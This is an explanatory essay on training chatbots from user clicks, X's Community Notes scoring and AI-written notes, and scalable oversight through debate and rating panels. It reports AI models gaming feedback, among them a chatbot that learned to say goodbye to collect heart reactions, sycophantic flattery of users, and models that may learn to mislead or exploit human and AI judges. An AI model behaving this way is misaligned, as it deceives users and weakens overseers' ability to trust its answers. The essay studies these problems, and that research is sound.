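Clicks also come from an unusual minority of users and conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people using Meta's chatbot give a "Love" reaction, a heart, to about one message in 1,000. These reactions cluster in areas such as companionship and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

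Han and colleagues then did roughly what OpenAI had done, but with a comparison group. They trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, then trained three otherwise identical chatbots, giving the reward model no weight in the first, a small weight in the second and a larger weight in the third. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted Loves | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
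|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot had learned to say goodbye, sometimes right after a user's greeting. Per million messages, the most heavily trained version received about 280 extra Loves and produced about 21,000 extra messages containing "bye". The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in Loves. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a Love in the training data, so 21,000 more of them should add only about 20 Loves. Most of the rest presumably came from a more cheerful tone, the most visible change.

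Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. The model predicted clicks very well but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so predicting clicks more accurately would not have helped.

The comparison with stock forecasts fails here because a chatbot trained on clicks changes to please the people rating it. Managers sometimes adjust their accounts to meet a forecast, and heavy buying can move a share price, but earnings don't usually change to please forecasters. If people reward a chatbot's kind answers, the next version will be kinder and get more clicks, and from the click data alone it will look like a better chatbot.

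### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

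But agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues allowed for this by having a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. They used Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. In all three, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, judging by the raters' figures.

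Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the results varied widely by dataset. Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3 points in Anthropic's data and −2 in Community Alignment. Arena voters usually judge replies to their own claims, whereas Anthropic's raters were asked to imagine they had written the message. People who click thumbs-up are also judging replies to their own messages, so the Arena figure may be the best guide to what clicks reward. But the datasets also differ in topics and models, and mistaken claims of this kind are one category among many.

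*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of approval more directly in two experiments, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The table shows how much approval changed the average rating on a seven-point scale.

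| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | "I was in the right" | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict (801 people) | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict (800 people) | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. They also described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so they don't seem to have noticed that it was flattering them. If users don't notice flattery, asking them to reward only honest answers would achieve little.

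The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live conversations, one version condemned people's behaviour whatever they had done, and they may have disliked unfair criticism more than they liked praise. (Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.)

Two newer studies do include something in between. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

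*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a different pattern in everyday tasks. People were less satisfied with a chatbot designed to be objective than with an ordinary one (average ratings of 3.76 and 4.41), but the ordinary one also scored higher on average for satisfaction and trust than two deliberately sycophantic versions. The safest conclusion from these studies is that people give blunt or critical answers lower ratings. Whether they want more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already gives seems to depend on the situation, and they probably want it most when discussing their own conduct.

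That may also help explain why a model that did well in an A/B test was unpopular within days. One flattering reply can be pleasant, but the same praise for every idea soon looks insincere. OpenAI hinted at this in its shorter statement, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Is a thumbs-down more informative?

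On CAPS, the number of negative picks predicted returns, but the number of positive picks hardly did. If users' clicks worked the same way, developers could rely mainly on thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong" but gives no data to support this.

There appears to be no direct evidence on which kind of click better predicts an answer's accuracy. Testing this would require answers whose accuracy someone had checked. The closest substitute is Han and colleagues' analysis of which new users were still active in their second week. When the share of thumbs-down feedback on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 7% lower. The same increase in thumbs-up feedback went with 5% higher odds, and in Loves with 8% higher odds. Thumbs-down was therefore a somewhat stronger signal of whether people came back than thumbs-up,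 and about as strong as Love, but these figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

The CAPS result also may not carry over to chatbots. A CAPS member who picked "underperform" was judging a company, while a chatbot user may be reacting to what a reply says about her. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave lower ratings to replies that criticised them, so users probably click thumbs-down on some good advice. They may also do so when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. A user who believes a false answer has no reason to click thumbs-down.

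Developers also can't correct the clicks just by using the share that are positive, as Avery and colleagues could with stock picks. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that the ratio of positive to negative feedback on Meta's AI characters differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict feedback well from the type of conversation alone, regardless of the quality of the answer. Comparing clicks only within the same type of conversation should reduce this problem.

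### How developers use clicks now

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B test looked good, but it did not say it would stop training on clicks.

*CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, describes in more detail how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues decided against training the model directly to maximise predicted user clicks, because people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, and rarely gave one to a useful clarifying question. Meta's main reward comes from trained raters, who have biases of their own. Meta uses predicted thumbs-ups only to help rank candidate answers to a user's message, and the best candidate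 becomes a training example. The team also tried a model that predicted thumbs-downs, but did not keep it.

Meta had two reward models, one trained on conversations with the public and the other on internal conversations. The first scored the twelfth version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the second did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tried that version on real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a sign that training has gone too far, and tries to keep a new version from scoring higher than its predecessor more than 65% of the time on either model.

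These checks can catch a model that has learned to score well with a reward model without pleasing users, but they are less likely to catch one that pleases users too much. Meta's final test is a week-long A/B test of engagement, and the main qualities it tracks include preachiness, needless refusals and emojis, but not unwarranted agreement. A sycophantic model might well pass this test, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval from a model made people more willing to use it again.

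## Community Notes: counting agreement across opposed groups

A developer who trains a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks rewards it for pleasing whoever clicks. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, uses a stricter test. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful, so even a popular note can stay hidden.

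### How a note gets its score

The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring model. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous the individual rater is. The factors f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note's score is i_n, its own helpfulness after allowing for generosity and viewpoint.

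The model uses only the table of ratings, with no data on raters' politics, and estimates the values that best reproduce those ratings. In practice, the viewpoint factor closely matches political ideology, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning raters, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

In the original design, Twitter showed a note if its score was at least 0.40. A score of −0.08 or lower meant "not helpful", and anything in between meant "needs more ratings".

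Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and the viewpoint factor is −1 for everyone on the left and +1 for everyone on the right. Two notes receive these ratings:

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | All raters who found it helpful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 96 of 110 (87%) | 0.325 |
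| Note B | 15 of 20 (75%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 0.50 |

With two groups, the best-fitting score is the average of the groups' percentages minus μ, which is 0.525 − 0.2 = 0.325 for note A and 0.70 − 0.2 = 0.50 for note B. Note B appears and note A doesn't, although A has more than three times as many helpful ratings and a larger share of its ratings are helpful. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have shown A and not B.

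The two sides count equally here, even though ten times as many left-leaning people rated note A. This is useful because raters are rarely a balanced sample. Most come across notes while browsing, so people who follow a post's author are more likely to rate notes on it. StockTwits users who follow people who agree with them see a similarly lopsided sample of opinion, and a plain average doesn't correct the imbalance.

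The example leaves out one feature of the model, a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on i_n, i_u and μ as on the viewpoint factors, so the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can. It also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. If n ratings from a balanced crowd point to a score of d, the fitted score is

i_n = d × n / (n + k)

where k is the strength of the penalty. With d = 0.6 and k = 3 (an invented value), five ratings give 0.375 and fifty give 0.57. Opinion is the same in both cases, but only the second note appears.

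The original system also ignored raters whose ratings matched a note's eventual label less than 66% of the time. Like the reliability weights for paid raters, this measured agreement with the consensus, not accuracy. But it counted only ratings made before the label appeared, so raters couldn't build a good record by copying the label.

### Did it work better than a vote?

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on random samples of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by the new model were 41% less likely to agree.

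In a second survey, in April 2022, the new model's effect was only 26%. The researchers had used the first survey to help choose among several candidate algorithms, so the winner's result was probably partly luck, as with the best of many variants on Chatbot Arena. The second survey also used a lower threshold for including notes than Twitter used for showing them. The new model probably beat the vote, but by a smaller margin than 41% to 22%.

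Democrats and Republicans both found its notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively. In the second survey, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

### Accuracy, spread and delay

These surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds, not whether the notes were accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own Community Notes team, reports that Matthew Allen and colleagues checked notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. That is a very good result, but medicine has plenty of authoritative sources, and notes on breaking news or politics may be less reliable.

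Notes also reduce the spread of the posts they appear on. When Twitter randomly chose which users could see notes, those who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Miller and colleagues cite two later studies. One found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and the other found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average.

The benefit depends on how early the note arrives. If a post gets 70% of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46% prevents only about 14% of the total. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that notes that reached a verdict typically took about six hours to do so. A small part of the delay is deliberate. Under a March 2025 version of its ranking rules, X holds every note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to three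 hours if a second model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status.

Most notes never appear at all. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of notes are stuck at "needs more ratings", a share that has been fairly stable for three years. In June 2026, 54% of the notes in this category had fewer than ten ratings, which is in practice the minimum for being shown. Taken together, these figures suggest that nearly half of all notes fail for lack of raters and about 40% fail despite having enough of them. (The two figures cover slightly different periods, so this is only a rough split.)

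A hidden note may be wrong, unnecessary or one of several on the same post, so hiding it doesn't always mean losing a correction. Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, examined 849 notes on 166 popular posts about the US election, all written on Election Day 2024. Only 24 of the notes were rated helpful. Every post had at least one note with more than 100 ratings, so a shortage of raters was probably not the main problem. Only 55 of the posts made a checkable claim, so many of the notes had little to correct.

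### Correct notes that one side rejects

The main criticism of Community Notes is that agreement between opposed groups is not the same as truth. Note A's ratings could equally belong to a partisan note that flatters the left or to an accurate note about a false rumour that the right believes, and the model would give both notes the same score.

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case from the Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated its vote counts, and the changing numbers became supposed evidence that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement all disputed this. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed. DiResta supports the idea behind Community Notes but concludes that even well-supported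 corrections often don't appear on intensely partisan subjects.

The designers, Wojcik and colleagues, acknowledge that their model needs at least a few people on each side to agree, and that in an extreme case it might work well only on trivial topics. They chose to risk missing good notes because they thought showing bad ones would do more damage to the community and its reputation. They add that Birdwatch had in practice produced good notes on contentious political and health topics.

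That is a reasonable choice for a public label, since a few bad notes could damage the programme's credibility. But someone would have to check the hidden notes to find out how many good ones the system misses, because the ratings can't separate a correct note that one side dislikes from a slanted one. The absence of a note also isn't a sign that a post is accurate.

A second weakness is that the method removes only bias that follows the viewpoint factor. If both sides overrate a note, perhaps because it has an impressive list of sources, that shared bias stays in the score. The method also doesn't correct for divisions the factor misses, such as one between doctors and patients. The original model used one factor because adding a second barely improved its predictions.

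Requiring agreement should make it hard for one side to push a bad note through, but it may make good notes easier to block. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. Raters found the note helpful within about three hours. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked its subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another.

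### Notes written by AI and rated by people

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that people trust the programme because of who judges the notes, not who writes them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, and about a year later it was showing 86% more notes each day.

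Early results looked very good for AI. R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes were shown, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI notes received 304 ratings for each one shown, while human notes received 908. However, AI writers choose from posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post, so the AI notes may have done better because the posts were more suitable.

Li and Bakker compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI system wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the posts the system had chosen. The last three rows of the table show how often raters selected a given reason for their rating.

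| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Praised for good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Criticised as unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Criticised as incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Fewer of the AI notes were shown, but they had usually arrived later and so had fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 versus 0.18 for the human notes). Raters who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time. When they had a preference, they chose the AI note 54.4% of the time.

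The AI's advantage also varied by viewpoint. In one version of the analysis, it was about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters gave AI notes better marks for sourcing and neutral language, while critics called them incorrect about as often as human notes. The AI also tended to take jokes and opinions literally, which helps explain why so many raters found its notes unnecessary.

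### When the platform writes most of the notes

X now runs the largest AI writer itself. In June 2026 its Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. According to DiResta, the six accounts that run it wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September. The programme was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. Raters still have to approve every note, but DiResta argues that X has regained much of its power over those decisions.

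Software also makes many of the decisions before anyone votes. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were shown. One of its models predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and others reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After a note is submitted, another model checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after only three.

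These filters save volunteers' scarce time. But they may make the problem with contested notes worse, because a system that selects for predicted agreement will tend to avoid contested posts. X's limits on AI writers add to the incentive to avoid them. A writer's hit rate is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A writer that often took on subjects like the Los Angeles vote count could soon lose most of its allowance. Miller and colleagues don't report how many correct notes the filters discard.

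### Training AI on agreement across groups

Li and colleagues also proposed using the ratings to train the AI writers, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict the ratings that many different kinds of user would give a draft. The system would calculate the draft's expected score, i_n, from those predictions and use it as the reward. A draft that delighted one side and annoyed the other would get a lower reward than one that both found fairly helpful.

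They recognised that a model could learn to exploit this reward too. If raters sometimes approve of inaccurate notes, training may produce notes that are persuasive and neutral in tone but wrong. It may also make every note bland, so they suggested rewarding originality as well. Pleasing two opposed groups is harder than pleasing one user, but the model still adapts to the people who judge it, as it does when trained on thumbs-up clicks.

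X has put a version of the idea into practice. The Community Writer uses a variant of X's Grok model, trained further on Community Notes data, which is meant to make its notes more helpful to raters. Miller and colleagues show that the whole system gets many notes approved, but they don't report how much the extra training contributed. They may have the data to find out, because on a random 10% of posts the system could also submit a note from ordinary Grok. The fuller proposal, with simulated raters and i_n as the reward, appears to have no published test.

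Researchers have also used the score to judge AI output. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) applies it to successive versions of notes that an AI revises in response to people's comments.

"Community feedback" doesn't always mean agreement across groups. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the term for training a model on data about which papers receive more citations. Citations measure popularity, and a paper can receive thousands from a single school of thought.

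The published evaluations of AI notes rely mainly on raters' approval, so they can't show whether the notes are accurate. Li and Bakker came closest to an outside check by looking up the cited websites in a database of media reliability. The AI's sources scored slightly higher for factual reporting than the human writers' sources, at 3.48 against 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the database covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers', and a note can misdescribe a reliable source.

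## Non-expert judges of answers they cannot check

Someone rating a Community Note can usually follow its links and read the sources, but many AI answers are harder to check. A rater with no training in physics can't tell whether an explanation of a fusion experiment is correct by reading it, and looking things up won't help much if she can't understand what she finds. Research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are is called *scalable oversight*.

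Stock picking is a poor guide to this problem. An amateur on CAPS may have noticed that one company's shops are always empty, and the site can combine thousands of such pieces of private information. A person choosing between two answers about fusion probably has no such information. She has only the answers and her sense of what sounds right, and the other judges have much the same. If a false answer is so convincing that each judge has only a 40% chance of choosing the true one, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding independent judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 101 judges, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

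To measure how well non-experts judge answers, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. The judges give verdicts, with or without help, and researchers score those verdicts using experts or an answer key. Researchers keep the judges ignorant by, for example, hiding a text from them, choosing obscure topics or limiting their time. All of these setups are substitutes for the real problem, which is judging the answers of a model that knows more than any available expert.

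### Listening to two models argue

One form of help is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single "consultant", a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

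| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate brought the non-experts close to the score of people who could read the stories, who got about 89% on similar questions. Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and using the most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. A debater who makes a false claim faces an opponent who has read the story, while a consultant has no opponent.

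The marked quotations were important to this success because a judge could trust them without knowing anything about the story. AI judges did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote. The debates therefore worked partly by giving judges facts they lacked, but many real questions have no agreed text to quote from.

Later experiments used factual claims about the world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. People with opposing prior beliefs reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

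In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two statements on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

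The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit, because the debate group started out worse than guessing. With only 92 people, its final score of 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing. But two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, scores rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so debate does seem to help, though people still got about two in five questions wrong.

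AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models already knew most of the answers and had little to learn from a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies using debate to help a weaker AI judge score a stronger model's answers. It cites earlier work on four oversight games, in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

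The usual comparison is also a weak test of debate, because a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time is much less useful than an ordinary chatbot, which can give its best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging questions on which they were unlikely to have any knowledge the model lacked, and the forms of help tested gave them no overall advantage. It adds that no known published test had shown human judges doing better with a special oversight method than by consulting a leading model. Consulting a model is only safe if it is trying to be accurate, though, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that.

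### Rating with an AI assistant

An assistant can also write critiques, find evidence or suggest answers. According to a summary in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's CriticGPT, which points out errors in computer code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested ten kinds of assistance on a fact-checking task. Raters, who could search the web, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. When they also saw an AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, they did better where it was right and no worse where it was wrong. But as raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds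 of assistance began to do harm.

Two follow-up studies covered a wider range of tasks. In one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), raters saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

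*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a worse pattern across 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting lies and unsafe plans as well as checking facts. The table shows the accuracy of three-rater panels. "Candidate answers" means the raters saw up to three suggested answers in random order. "Subtasks" means a model split the question into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about.

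| Help given to raters | All items | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | about 36% |
| Candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Assisted panels had about the same overall accuracy as unassisted ones but corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Because these are comparisons between groups, they don't cleanly establish cause and effect. But the result resembles what happened when crowdworkers saw GPT-4's suggested labels, and the explanation is probably the same. Raters who start from a model's answer are likely to repeat its errors, so their judgments become more correlated with the model's.

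### When models learn from the verdicts

A judge's mistakes matter more if developers train on her verdicts, because training can then favour wrong answers that she tends to accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) seemed to show this happening in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on rewards meant to resemble human approval, then had people judge the answers within 3 minutes, or 10 for computer programs. People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often than answers from before the training, although the new answers were hardly more often correct.

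This result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, though the rerun covered only one experiment and doesn't rule it out.

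Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training models to win debates before a weaker AI judge improved their accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. In another experiment they cite, debate training reduced this kind of exploitation compared with standard training on AI feedback. *RLHS* (2025) tests a different remedy, collecting feedback after simulating the consequences of a model's advice. In its human study, a model trained on immediate reactions scored slightly higher for immediate satisfaction, but the one trained on the later feedback served users' actual interests better.

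*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that conversational AI was more persuasive than skilled people who had strong incentives to persuade. The study didn't test whether people can recognise a false answer, and a persuasive model can argue for the truth too. But the finding makes it risky to show every judge the same one-sided argument, because that argument could mislead the whole panel at once.

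### Does adding judges help?

Few studies report how accuracy changes with the number of human judges, and the panels are small. The table compares the average judge with a panel's combined verdict.

| Study and task | One judge | Panel | Judges per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: debates about hidden stories | 88% | 95–98% | up to 6 |
| Jain and colleagues: fact-checking sentences | 75.1% | 80.6% | 5.5 on average |
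| Carro and colleagues: obscure topics, after a debate | about 59% | 62.5% | 3 |
| Xu and colleagues: mixed tasks | 43.5% | 49.9% | 3 |

The first row uses votes weighted by each judge's confidence, and the others use simple votes. In the third row, the figure for one judge is the pooled result above. That row's gain could easily be chance, since it rests on only 72 panels.

Panels did best in the debates about stories. If judges who are each right 88% of the time made fully independent errors, a majority of five would be right 98.6% of the time, which is close to what Khan and colleagues found. With good evidence in front of them, judges seem to have made mostly separate mistakes. (The debaters' mistakes may have varied too, and on 47 questions the gain amounts to only three to five more correct answers.)

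Pooling people's verdicts also helped when each judge heard only one consultant. The researchers had chosen at random which answer each consultant defended, so the panel had often heard both sides even though no individual judge had. When an AI judge voted repeatedly on debates, three votes raised its accuracy by 4 points and more votes added nothing. When it heard a consultant instead, extra votes slightly lowered its accuracy.

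In fact-checking, shared errors reduce the gain from majority voting. If raters who are right 75.1% of the time made independent errors, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time, but Jain and colleagues observed 80.6%. A rough calculation suggests that even an unlimited panel would be right on only about 84% of sentences. It assumes that each sentence has its own probability p that a rater judges it correctly, that raters judge any given sentence independently of one another, and that p varies across sentences according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. An unlimited panel is then right on every sentence where p is above one half and wrong wherever it is below, and the curve that fits both 75.1% and 80.6% puts about 84% of sentences above one half.

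If these assumptions are about right, going from five or six raters to thousands would add only 3 or 4 percentage points and make the panel almost certain to be wrong on the other 16% of sentences. The AI fact-checker in the same study scored 87.7%.

In Xu and colleagues' data, panels helped even though the average rater was right less than half the time. On questions with many possible answers, mistaken raters often choose different wrong answers, so two correct votes can win. Panels made little or no difference on two tasks that involved detecting deception. When raters looked for sabotage by AI agents, individuals were right 43.8% of the time and panels 42.2%, a difference of one item in 64. On a task called Web of Lies, both scored 73.3%. On a third deception task, accuracy rose from 77.8% for individuals to 83.3% for panels.

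Discussing a debate in small groups didn't make people more accurate either. In Carro and colleagues' study, their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Expanding AI panels from three to seven judges also brought no reliable gain, but this was a severe test. The researchers had given just under or just over half of each panel a false belief about the topic, so adding judges also added more with the same false belief. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models with different personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

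### Do people add anything to an AI judge?

People can improve on the results of a more accurate AI if they are right where it is wrong and someone can tell when to listen to them. Jain and colleagues achieved this by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and using the human majority's verdict otherwise. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts there added about 30 correct answers and raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other cutoffs also worked. Giving the human raters the AI's evidence without its verdict raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

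The same approach helped much less on other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that the combination was 69.3% accurate and the AI alone 68.9%, a difference of about four items in 952. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The AI's confidence poorly predicted which items these were, and on the deception tasks it didn't predict them at all.

Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement. Their AI judge, a Claude Sonnet model, was right on 65.3% of items, and unassisted panels of three people were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong, so always choosing correctly between the two would score 78.0%. This ceiling overstates the potential gain because people can be right by luck. If every question had two possible answers, tossing a coin would correct half of the AI's errors and raise the ceiling to about 83%. Achieving the gain requires picking out the good corrections,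 which no one can do reliably so far. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, even the best selection rule for each scored 0.3 percentage points below the better single source on average.

People seem to add more than a second AI would. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. By the formula for correlated raters, adding the human panel to one AI judge would add about 0.4 of an independent judge, while adding the other AI would add about 0.25. But these models were weaker than the best available in late 2026, and people may add less to a judge that makes fewer mistakes.

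When a panel of non-experts disagrees with an AI, that seems to be a reason to have an expert check the AI's answer first, but not a good enough reason to reject it. When only one of them was right, it was the AI 55% of the time, so overruling the AI at every disagreement would have lowered accuracy. When both were right or both were wrong, the AI was right 69% of the time. On questions with two possible answers, the panel and the AI disagreed in the first case and agreed in the second.
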